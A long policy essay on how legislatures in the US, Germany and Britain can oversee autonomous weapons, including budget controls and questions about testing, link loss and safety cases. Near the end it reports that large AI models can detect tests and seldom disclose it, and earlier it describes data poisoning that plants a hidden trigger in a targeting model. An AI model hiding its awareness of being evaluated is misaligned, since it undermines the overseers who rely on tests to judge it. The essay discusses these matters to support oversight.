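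On balance, the bill would improve on a directive that the deputy secretary can waive and the department can rewrite. It would be much stronger if it kept the three approvals, required the test director's agreement before fielding and replaced the committee veto with a vote of Congress. The Pentagon could also publish each year how many weapons it reviewed, approved and refused, and how many reviews it waived. The bill requires an annual report until 2037, but only to the defence committees, and does not specify what the report must contain.

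## How legislatures learn of a project and stop it

A legislature rarely has to prove that a weapon is dangerous in order to stop it. Most military projects need new money every few years, so a project usually ends by default if legislators leave it out of the budget. But legislators can only use this power if they know that a project exists and get to vote on its money.

### What Congress can demand

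The yearly NDAA authorises programmes and sets conditions on them, but does not fund them. The armed services committees write it, and in return for their support they receive detailed budget documents and can insist on changes, such as an extra test. But a project can start inside a broad research budget before any bill mentions it by name.

The money comes from the appropriations committees, whose bills and reports divide it among thousands of budget lines. Control of spending is Congress's strongest power, because the Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The usual way round this limit is to move money from something else. Section 1001 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA, would let the defence secretary transfer up to $6 billion between authorisations, but not to an item that Congress has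 denied. The House's spending bill would cap transfers at $3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

The strength of a ban on funding denied items depends on how "item" is defined. In 2019, after Congress gave President Trump less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, the Pentagon moved $2.5 billion towards it and argued that Congress had never denied that particular item. An appeals court ruled against the transfer in 2020, but the Supreme Court had already let the spending go ahead.

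Congress can also withhold part of a budget until officials deliver a report. Section 837 of the Senate committee's bill would limit money for the defence secretary's travel and for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that develops and buys drones. The limits would last until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier laws already required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Officials evidently miss deadlines when they face no consequences. Several other clauses in the bill also restrict travel budgets, which are a good target because cutting them inconveniences the responsible officials without weakening the military. But officials can often release the money by submitting a thin report.

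Several laws require the Pentagon to notify Congress about autonomous weapons. It must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and until 2029 it must report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The NDAA for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's senior review. Some legislators may therefore know how many weapons have gone through that review, even though the public does not. None of these requirements gives a committee the right to reject a weapon, and they may not cover a drone that the army labels semi-autonomous.

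Hearings let members question officials in public or behind closed doors, and committees can issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. The majority party normally controls both hearings and subpoenas. Senator Ruben Gallego, whose party was in the minority, could ask Hegseth about the directive's rewrite but could not make him reply. Officials who appear can promise a written answer later or say the answer is secret.

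Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office have more time than most legislators to read documents and interview staff. They publish much of what they find, including October's survey of ten military AI projects, but they can only recommend changes. Their work also depends on someone keeping records, and Section 929 of the Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon preserve videos, chat logs and legal opinions from its maritime strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. The same bill would repeal a requirement for the auditors to assess missile defence programmes, so Congress sometimes gives up oversight without pressure from a secretive ministry.

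### Two projects that Congress ended

In the early 2000s the Bush administration wanted to study a nuclear bomb that would burrow into the ground and destroy deep bunkers. Officials said the project, called the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, was only a study, but their 2005 budget projected that it would spend about $485 million over five years. David Hobson, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear weapons spending, did not believe anyone would spend so much on a study. Congress refused the $27.6 million requested for 2005.

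The administration asked for less money for 2006. In April 2005 the National Academies reported that using such a weapon near a city could kill from thousands to more than a million people. By October the administration had dropped its request for the nuclear study, and work shifted to conventional bombs.

Congress ended Total Information Awareness in stages. This Pentagon research programme aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. It caused an uproar after newspapers described it in late 2002. In February 2003 Congress barred its use against Americans without further authorisation and threatened to cut off its funding unless the Pentagon explained the programme within 90 days. The Pentagon sent a report in May and changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the name, but Congress cut off the funding in September.

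Congress stopped the programme that the public knew about but let some of its technology continue in secret. The law exempted some foreign intelligence tools, described in a classified annex, and journalists later reported that several components had moved to a research office linked to the National Security Agency.

In both cases members of Congress could point to a named project with its own budget, and neither project yet had factories or thousands of workers for other members to defend. Opposition also came from both parties. An autonomous drone would be harder to stop if a general research budget paid for its software, or if Congress first noticed it after a factory had opened. These precedents are better evidence for early disclosure than for Congress's ability to stop any weapon it opposes.

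### Drone money outside the regular budget

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which some reports call the Defense Autonomous Working Group, absorbed an earlier effort to field thousands of cheap drones. It received $225.9 million for 2026. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

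Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was supposed to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. The armed services committees write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, so the appropriations committees lose much of their usual control.

Legislatures may also lose much of the detail about how defence money will be spent. The reconciliation law of 2025 provided $156.2 billion for defence and gave the Pentagon until September 2029 to commit it. Some of its provisions did not specify which type of account the money belonged to, and no explanatory statement linked them to budget lines, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). When the Senate Appropriations Committee published spending tables for 2026, it put some sums in brackets because the Pentagon had not yet sent Congress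 a detailed plan for them.

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that this route gave officials more flexibility about when to commit the money and suited technology that was changing quickly. The group would have up to five years to spend the money, an official said in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The argument for flexibility has some merit, because a drone chosen when officials draft a budget may be obsolete by the time the money arrives.

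If a project needs a new funding vote every year, a sceptical majority can stop it by doing nothing. But once Congress has granted five years of funding, opponents must pass a new law to take back what remains, and the president can veto that law.

Congress would have been giving up this control in return for very little public information. The request, published as the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) under the Pentagon's newer name, divides the $53.6 billion into five parts and describes each in a short paragraph:

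| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned air, sea and ground systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones and other unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying autonomous systems in places under threat | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let systems work together | $4.5 billion |
| Personnel, exercises and training | $4.3 billion |

Less than a third of the $54 billion request would buy unmanned systems, and the public document does not show how many of those systems could choose their own targets. More details are available only at a higher classification. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials had been "tight-lipped" about the group's progress and functions since its creation in 2025.

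The appropriators did not adopt the plan. According to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026), none of the spending bills in Congress relied on reconciliation, so the group's request was among the biggest losses. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the House committee gave the group the $1 billion in the regular request and called the wider funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's reconciliation requests into regular appropriations and add $3 billion for the group. Even then, the group would receive less than a tenth of what the Pentagon requested for it.

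The senators had a good answer to the argument about speed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the Pentagon had committed only half of the money almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law. The senators also complained that one-off sums make it hard for companies to plan, and they added new reporting requirements. They were mainly concerned with stable funding, not with whether anyone could control the drones. Even so, moving the money into regular appropriations would improve oversight, because the group would have to explain to Congress every year what it had bought.

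MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that in July the House passed a budget resolution allowing only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and that the Senate did not act. By early December, reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end, according to a Defense Daily headline.

Refusing the extra money might not end the plan. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. It would still need Congress to approve a new budget, or have to stay within the limits on transfers. A transfer of $6 billion would be small next to the original request but more than 25 times what the group received for 2026.

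### A command that may not wait for a law

Hegseth said that the reconciliation money would also support the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants operating by 1 October 2027. Unlike most commands, it would be able to buy weapons, as an armed service does, as well as deploy them. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee supports such a command, but that the chair of its House counterpart has indicated it may face difficulty.

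The command's planners have prepared for Congress to refuse the powers they want. In a memo of 30 November, Owen West and Max Strasiser promised to consult Congress about those powers by the end of the year. They added that if no legislation came, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", Vincent reported.

The secretary can delegate only powers he already has, so the memo is less defiant than it sounds. He cannot create a budget for the command or give it purchasing powers that the law reserves for the armed services. But he can do a lot without a new law. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had already created a new manager for unmanned systems by memo. In October he told officials to look for rules that slowed the adoption of technology and that they could change without Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous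 Weapons Production*.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the president establish a unified combatant command and tell Congress up to 60 days later, and George W. Bush ordered the creation of Africa Command in 2007 without a special law. Vincent reported that a new command needs authorisation in law, which probably overstates Congress's power. Congress has more control over the command's funding and authority to buy weapons.

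Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026). They will choose the subjects of hearings and decide when to issue subpoenas, so senators who had to wait for Hegseth to answer a letter will be able to summon him. They will also write the first drafts of spending bills.

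Democrats will still be able to stop an expansion more easily than they can require a better test. The president can veto a law that makes developers prove control, but Democrats do not need his signature to leave the $53.6 billion out of a budget.

A stopgap budget would have much the same effect as a refusal. The current one expires on 11 December 2026, and some leading Democrats want another short one to last until they take over. Stopgap budgets usually keep programmes near the previous year's spending, so the drone group would get roughly $226 million a year unless Congress made an exception. That would halt the expansion without anyone having judged the weapons. Democrats may not want fewer of these weapons, since Coons and Reed want to match Chinese and Russian investment.

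### A veto in Berlin and advice in London

German legislators have more precise control over individual purchases. Since the early 1980s, the defence ministry has had to bring large purchases to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, which can block them before the contract is signed. The threshold is now €25 million, low enough to include even modest drone orders. This kind of committee veto is routine in Germany but would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

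The committee can use this power to force a public debate. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming Germany's leased Heron TP drones because they thought the country had not debated it enough. The committee approved the missiles in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed many minds. The drones had human pilots. The delay did not stop the project, but the government had to justify it to legislators who could block it.

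In February 2026 the committee approved first orders, worth about €540 million, for attack drones from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark. Members reportedly also lowered the ceiling on later orders. The public argument was more about the cost and the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark than about how the drones find their targets. The committee can refuse a contract for any reason, but it is a budget committee, and the ministry does not have to show members that soldiers can control the weapons it buys.

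The committee also sees a weapon late and may have no say in its design, because companies can develop a drone with private money and bring the ministry a finished product. The ministry could split a purchase into orders below €25 million, although committee members would probably notice if it did so often.

The British Parliament has much less control over individual weapons. The House of Commons approves defence spending in very large sums, and it has not refused any government request for money since 1919. Committees can investigate and make recommendations, and governments usually reply within two months.

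In December 2023, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, the report of the most thorough parliamentary inquiry into autonomous weapons. The committee took evidence in public from ministers, officers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life and put Parliament at the centre of decisions about them.

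The government replied in February 2024 that it did not intend to adopt an official definition. The ministry published internal rules on dependable AI that November, and in June 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review called for far greater use of autonomous systems. The Lords inquiry asked about control and may have influenced the rules, but its members had no vote on the contracts or the policy. The German committee, by contrast, could stop a drone project without asking about control. The inquiry's lasting contribution is its published evidence, which anyone can use to question a minister.

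### Notice within 72 hours

Legislators find it harder to oversee a weapon when its use is secret. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a designated oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The duty would cover offensive software that can start an attack without a person approving it at the time and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

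The notice would name the targets and the foreseeable side effects. It would confirm that officials had established who was responsible for the deployment and had weighed the expected harm against the military gain, but it would not include the secret evidence. Committee members could then privately question the staff who did the review. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write a false summary but will struggle to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions. They admit that nobody has directly tested this in secret oversight.

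Oversight bodies in six countries were scored on five points: legal access to secrets, power to compel evidence, closed meetings, public findings and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six have legal access of some kind and can meet in private. But most of the laws keep committees from learning about a particular operation that is about to start or has already started, which is the information a notice would give them.

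| Oversight body | Main obstacle to receiving the notice |
|---|---|
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | It generally cannot examine an ongoing operation, and the prime minister must agree that an operation is over |
| Australia's joint committee on intelligence and security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
| France's parliamentary delegation on intelligence | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
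| Germany's parliamentary control panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India's standing committee on defence | It has no legal right to secret briefings |
| The US intelligence committees | They can receive notice of covert action, but not of every military operation |

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American pair of committees, could lawfully receive the notice today. They think the pattern reflects a bargain in which governments shared secrets with legislators who promised not to second-guess operations in progress. As a check, they had three instances of a language model score the same laws. All three rated only the American committees as clearly qualifying, although their scores matched the researchers' exactly in only 53% of cases.

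The count is a little too strict. British law also lets the committee consider information that the agencies volunteer, so a government could send the notice, though nobody could force it to. In the United States, Malik and colleagues say that Congress hears about military cyber operations only in quarterly briefings, but other sections of the same code require written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. US law is therefore closer to the proposed system than they suggest, though these notices come after the operation rather than when it is authorised.

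The case studies are also weaker than the reading of the laws. Two of the three concern attacks attributed to Russia and China, which lack independent legislatures, so a duty to notify the legislature would achieve little there.

Malik and colleagues point to Canada as a model. A committee of parliamentarians there may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister has to give reasons, and the committee can begin once the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to send the record at the start, so that someone outside the government holds a copy even while the review waits. This duty would have to apply whenever a commander authorises an autonomous weapon. If it applied only after an internal finding, a government could avoid it by never completing the finding.

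The notice could arrive three days after authorisation, when the weapon might already have done its damage. The proposal would help legislators to question decisions, and might make officials more careful, but it would not give anyone a veto. The same idea could work for a loitering munition, with one notice when the military first approves it for a theatre of war. Notices for every launch would be too many for a committee to review.

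### What public hearings can add

Legislators who learn a secret often cannot do much with it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government interpreted its surveillance powers. He could not disclose the interpretation, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later. A committee that meets in secret can check facts that the public cannot, but it may be unable to tell voters why those facts matter.

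Political scientists call regular inspection by legislators "police patrol" oversight, and reliance on complaints from outsiders "fire alarm" oversight. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because patrols take time and win few votes. Public debate was the alarm that ended Total Information Awareness. Secret weapons set off few alarms because engineers, journalists and victims' families cannot complain about a system they don't know exists.

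Public hearings can still settle some questions without disclosing secrets. Engineers can explain what kinds of test would be convincing, and villagers or their advocates can describe the harm a mistaken strike does. Afina (2023), in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, argues that openness about military spending helps keep defence under democratic control, and budgets are a sensible place to begin. A ministry could publish how much it spends on weapons that select their own targets without revealing how they work, but the five short paragraphs on $53.6 billion do not give that figure.

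No public forum can verify that a secret weapon passed its tests, so people have to rely on someone who has seen the results. A published summary is more credible if that person does not work for the ministry. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee writes its own reports, though the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed. The committee prints asterisks in place of the removed passages so readers can see where text is missing.

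## What developers should be able to answer about control

Officials who speak about autonomous weapons usually promise that people will stay involved. The British defence minister Luke Pollard promised "context-appropriate human involvement" along with legal, safety and control safeguards, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) noted that his ministry has used the same phrase while hiring 26 companies to develop targeting software. The promise may be sincere, but no weapon could be shown to break it, because it doesn't specify who is involved, when, or what that person can do.

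Legislators learn more by asking how one particular weapon behaves. For Lapwing, the imaginary drone that hunts one model of tank, eight questions cover most of what they need to know:

1. What may it attack, where and for how long?
2. How often does it mistake a civilian for a target?
3. What does it do when the radio link fails?
4. Who can stop it, and how fast?
5. What happens after a software update?
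6. Can an enemy deceive or seize it?
7. What does it record?
8. Whose orders does it obey, and should it refuse unlawful ones?

### Limits on targets, place and time

A good answer to the first question gives specific limits, with numbers, and explains what enforces them. For example, Lapwing might be limited to attacking one model of tank, inside a boundary that the commander draws before launch, with a warhead that cannot arm after 60 minutes. Saying that Lapwing "will engage only lawful military objectives" is evasive, because the law already requires that of every weapon.

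Britain's main rulebook on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It requires developers to define the conditions they designed a system for, and it requires measures to restrict the system's behaviour, such as limits on place, time or function. The United Nations expert group reached a similar conclusion in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

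A limit built into the drone is more reliable than one in the manual, which a tired crew may forget. But a built-in limit still depends on sensors. If Lapwing finds its position by satellite and the enemy jams the signal, it has to estimate where it is from its speed and heading, and the error grows as it flies. The developer should know how large that error can get. If it could be 500 metres after half an hour, the lock should stop the warhead from arming within 500 metres of the boundary.

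### How many alerts are wrong

Developers often answer the question about civilians with an accuracy figure. Suppose Lapwing detects 95% of the tanks it passes and raises a false alarm for 2% of other objects. It flies over 10,000 objects, including cars, tractors, sheds and wrecks, and 100 of them are the right model of tank.

- It flags 95 of the 100 tanks.
- It also flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, which is 198.
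- Of its 293 alerts, 95 are correct, or about 32%.

Roughly two in three of Lapwing's alerts are wrong, even though both of the developer's figures are true. If Lapwing attacked everything it flagged, about the same share of its attacks would hit the wrong target.

This happens because real targets are rare, and a test that includes many of them can easily hide the problem. JSP 936 says that developers may need to over-represent rare objects in their data so that a model learns to classify them. That makes sense for training, but in a test with 5,000 tanks and 5,000 other objects, Lapwing would raise 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false ones with the same error rates, and its developer could report that 98% of alerts were correct. For even 90% to be correct over the real landscape, Lapwing's false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

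A good answer therefore gives the share of alerts that are correct where the army plans to fight, along with the numbers of targets and civilian vehicles used in the estimate. It also breaks the errors down by type of object. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 objects that are not targets are tractors, and Lapwing flags 100 of them and 98 of everything else. The overall false alarm rate is still 2%, but for tractors it is 20%.

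The British rules let developers argue that a system that replaces human decisions is no riskier than the people it replaces. This is close to the comparison Simpson and Müller proposed, and it needs the same figures for human soldiers.

### What a clean test record proves

"We had no failures in testing" sounds reassuring, but its value depends on the number of tests. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

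(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so **p ≈ 3/n**,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, at least 95% of such test series would have turned up a failure.

After 100 flights without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3%. Showing that Lapwing fails less than once in 1,000 flights takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, or more than 4,700 if one fails. A standard of one in a million would take three million flights, so no army could demonstrate it through test flights alone.

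Failures on battlefields are not independent. Suppose the army flies Lapwing 300 times at each of ten sites without a failure. If failures depend mainly on the site's vegetation, light and local vehicles, the army has effectively run ten independent trials instead of 3,000. With ten trials, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%, so Lapwing might still fail in a quarter of the places where the army could send it.

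Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentified vehicles in the desert. They also warn that engineers who keep adjusting a weapon at one test site can make it perform worse elsewhere, even in surroundings that its training covered.

An enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails and recreate them. Every Lapwing runs the same software, so a trick that fools one will probably fool them all, whereas different soldiers make different mistakes. Developers can run millions of trials in simulation, but these test the drone against an engineer's idea of a battlefield. A developer should be able to state how many different places, seasons and countermeasures the trials covered, and who chose them.

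### Losing the link and stopping an attack

An operator can abort only while the radio works. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators. Britain wants swarms that keep working when communications degrade, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Losing the link is an ordinary condition for such weapons, so developers should test it as thoroughly as normal flight.

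JSP 936 tells teams to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A Lapwing that fails safe would break off and land on empty ground when it loses contact. One that fails operational would keep searching for targets, which is what the army wants it for. A good answer includes which it does, after how many seconds, and whether the commander can choose before each launch, for example to let it continue over open desert but not near a village.

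The developer should also measure how long it takes to stop an attack. Suppose Lapwing dives at 40 metres per second. The operator needs six seconds to recognise a tractor and two to press the button, the signal takes one second, and the drone needs three to pull out. Lapwing travels 480 metres in those 12 seconds. If its dive starts 400 metres from the target, an operator with these reactions cannot prevent the attack once the dive has begun.

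Developers asked "who can stop it?" should be able to name a specific post. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability and a written record whenever the role passes to someone else. Legislators can ask whether that officer has the authority to ground every Lapwing after an accident.

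Developers should also be able to say whether anyone other than the operator can disable a weapon. A supplier that can shut down a faulty drone can use the same control to shut down working drones during a war. Some British policymakers worry about a foreign "kill switch" because the country depends heavily on American technology, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

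### After a software update

Test results apply only to the version tested. If engineers retrain Lapwing's recognition model, then strictly speaking the count of clean trials goes back to zero. Nobody will fly 3,000 sorties after every monthly update, so a good developer decides in advance which changes need which tests. A corrected map might need a day of checks, while a retrained model would need new flights. Calling an update minor is evasive unless someone other than the developer has agreed on what counts as minor.

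JSP 936 requires tests of old behaviour as well as new, because a model can lose one skill while it gains another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Lapwing might learn to find tanks under netting and, as a result, start to mistake covered hay wagons for tanks.

Replaying recorded images is an inexpensive way to catch such errors. The Ukrainian database that Britain is opening to up to 12 companies covers more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks and artillery, enough for a large test after every update. But a model may do well on images that were used to train it, so the British rules require separate data for training, testing and independent verification.

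Lundgren and Wood doubt that anyone could properly test a weapon that kept learning during combat, because it would change after every test. For now, developers should be able to confirm that their weapon learns only between missions and that nobody loads a new version until testers have approved it.

### Deception and capture

When asked about enemy interference, a developer should be able to describe what happened when an independent team attacked Lapwing with decoys, paint and false satellite signals. This is a better answer than "military-grade encryption", which makes it hard to send the drone false commands but doesn't stop it from mistaking a plywood tank for a real one. The army loses a drone if Lapwing dives on a decoy, but farmers may be at risk if the enemy can disguise a tank as a tractor, because engineers may respond by loosening the drone's definition of a tank.

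British developers must also consider data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data that a model learns from. They might add images that teach Lapwing to ignore any tank with a certain mark on its turret. The drone would pass every ordinary trial, because testers would have no reason to paint that mark on a tank. Testing therefore gives poor protection, so developers have to know where their data came from. JSP 936 requires them to record the data's history from collection onwards.

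Sooner or later an enemy will also recover a Lapwing intact. The developer should assume that the enemy can read everything on board, and be able to explain why this would not give them access to the rest of the fleet. For example, each drone might carry its own codes, which expire after one mission.

### What the weapon records

According to War on the Rocks, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon operating with no human involvement. Investigators need the weapon's records to confirm a claim like that.

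A developer who says a system is fully auditable should list the records it keeps. For Lapwing, the list should include the software version, the type of target, the boundary, the launch order, any later commands and the images that triggered the attack. The images are the hardest to keep, because Lapwing destroys itself and jamming may prevent it from sending them. The launcher can store everything known before take-off, and the drone can try to transmit one compressed picture before impact. The developer should admit that some attacks will still leave no picture.

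Even a complete technical log may not show whether an attack was legally authorized. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can show whether an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. A log might prove that somebody entered a commander's code, but investigators would still need the order itself to find out whether that commander had the right to attack in that sector.

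Developers can also keep a record of each version of the software. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes "system cards" for AI in general, generated automatically with every release. Each card lists the system's purpose, versions, data sources, test results, known hazards and responsible contacts. A digital signature guards against tampering, and a reviewer can compare two cards to see what changed. The British ministry has a template for a similar "model card", which it circulates internally. A defence ministry could produce a secret card for reviewers and a shorter one for the public from the same file.

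### Orders and refusals

A developer who says that Lapwing "answers to the chain of command" has not said whether one person at the top could use the weapon alone. A good answer lists, by post, who can launch it, change its target or switch it off, and states how many people must agree. It also states whether the developer has kept any means of access.

Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must. Engineers can already arrange this in a limited sense. They can prevent Lapwing's warhead from arming near any hospital on a list, whoever gives the order, and they can test that this safeguard works.

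Judging whether an order is lawful is much harder. An attack is unlawful if its expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sanders (2024) explains in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that the value of the same strike changes with the time, the place and the state of the battle, so this judgment is not a mathematical calculation. Sanders, a legal researcher and former Australian Army officer, notes that designers or commanders could instead block in advance any strike for which the system cannot properly assess these factors.

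A machine that judged legality would also refuse many lawful orders. Suppose that 10 orders in 10,000 are unlawful, and that the machine refuses 95% of those and 2% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 210 orders, of which only about 10 would be unlawful. Commanders would soon demand an override, and anyone giving an unlawful order would use it.

A better design would have the machine send doubtful orders to a second officer for confirmation. Officers could manage to check 210 orders in 10,000, and anyone giving an unlawful order would then need an accomplice. People would also still make the decision. Australian policy explicitly rules out transferring accountability to a technology, so a commander could not plead that the drone had not flagged the order.

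### The safety case

A safety case brings these answers together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For Lapwing, the developer might claim that the drone is acceptably safe for one-hour hunts over open desert, and then support that claim with narrower ones:

| Claim | Evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lapwing attacks only inside its area | Tests of the warhead lock, including under jamming | Its position error stays below 500 metres |
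| It rarely attacks anything except the tank | Trials at many sites, with errors for each type of object | Civilian traffic is light, and enemy decoys resemble those in the trials |
| An operator can stop it while the link works | Timed trials with ordinary crews | The operator notices the mistake at least 480 metres from impact |
| Crews use it only as approved | Training records and exercises | Commanders respect the limits under pressure |

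The column of assumptions is probably the most useful to a legislator. Checking the lock takes an engineer, but anyone can question an assumption, for example by asking what happens if refugees start driving across the desert.

JSP 936 requires developers to analyse the particular risks of AI and include them in the wider safety case. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that some of those risks are hard to quantify. It sees no general solution at present except "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. Lapwing's warhead lock is an example. It is simple and separate from the recognition model, so engineers can test it thoroughly and it still works when the model is wrong.

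A developer can also write a safety case without properly checking that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. Legislators should therefore ask who tried to prove the safety case wrong, and what the developer changed as a result.

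The British rules come close to stopping projects that cannot show control. They forbid using AI where difficulty gathering adequate evidence leaves too much risk, and they require a halt when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. But their cover note calls them an "aiming point", and teams that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk.

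The approval process also has a weakness. The most serious risks go to one of the ministry's top two civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. But teams rate the risk that remains if their safeguards work as intended, even though the question is whether they work. An optimistic team could give its project a low rating and so keep the decision at a lower level.

### Legal review and Australia's system of control

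A developer's statement that its lawyers have approved a weapon may be true but reveal little. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not set an acceptable error rate or require states to publish their findings.

Reviewing a rifle is fairly simple, because testers can count how often its bullets hit a target at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, Sanders explains, reviewers must also judge whether its software identifies objects well enough, and whether it will abort if something else enters the area its warhead would damage. Someone must first decide how reliable the weapon has to be, which Sanders regards as a policy decision. A useful answer from a developer therefore includes the standard the weapon was tested against and whether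 it met that standard.

Australia described a broader approach in a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks. Its "system of control" has nine stages, from government strategy through testing and legal review to rules of engagement and an evaluation after each action. People exercise control at every stage, so the law need not require anyone to approve each strike. The idea has some merit, because a geographical limit that engineers set a year earlier may protect a village better than an operator with ten seconds to decide.

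Sanders finds the system useful but sees two dangers. The system mostly describes what modern armed forces already do, so officials could adopt it without changing anything. It also has so many stages that everyone can assume checking the law was somebody else's job. The Accountable Officer in the 2026 policy partly addresses the second problem, although the post passes to someone else as a weapon moves from purchase to service. The policy still sets no performance figures.

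A software update can mean that a weapon needs another legal review. An instruction from the Australian Department of Defence (2020) required legal review of any "new or materially modified" weapon. A new version of Lapwing that can attack trucks as well as tanks has surely been materially modified, but lawyers could disagree about a version that only recognises tanks from further away.

Reviewers also need the right to see the evidence, and a ministry can most easily secure that right before it signs a contract. Once the army depends on a drone, its supplier has much less reason to hand over training data. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) calls procurement a pivotal mechanism for putting commitments on responsible military AI into practice.

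An ally's software is even harder to check. The Cove (2026), an Australian Army website, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to decide whether to rely on a partner's targeting system. The officer has no doctrine to follow and improvises a test question.

### Weapons that use large general models

Lapwing's recognition model only labels images, and testers can count its mistakes. Large general models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, can also plan missions, summarise intelligence and direct other software. They are harder to test because they can often detect when they are being tested.

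The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models also do not always disclose when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

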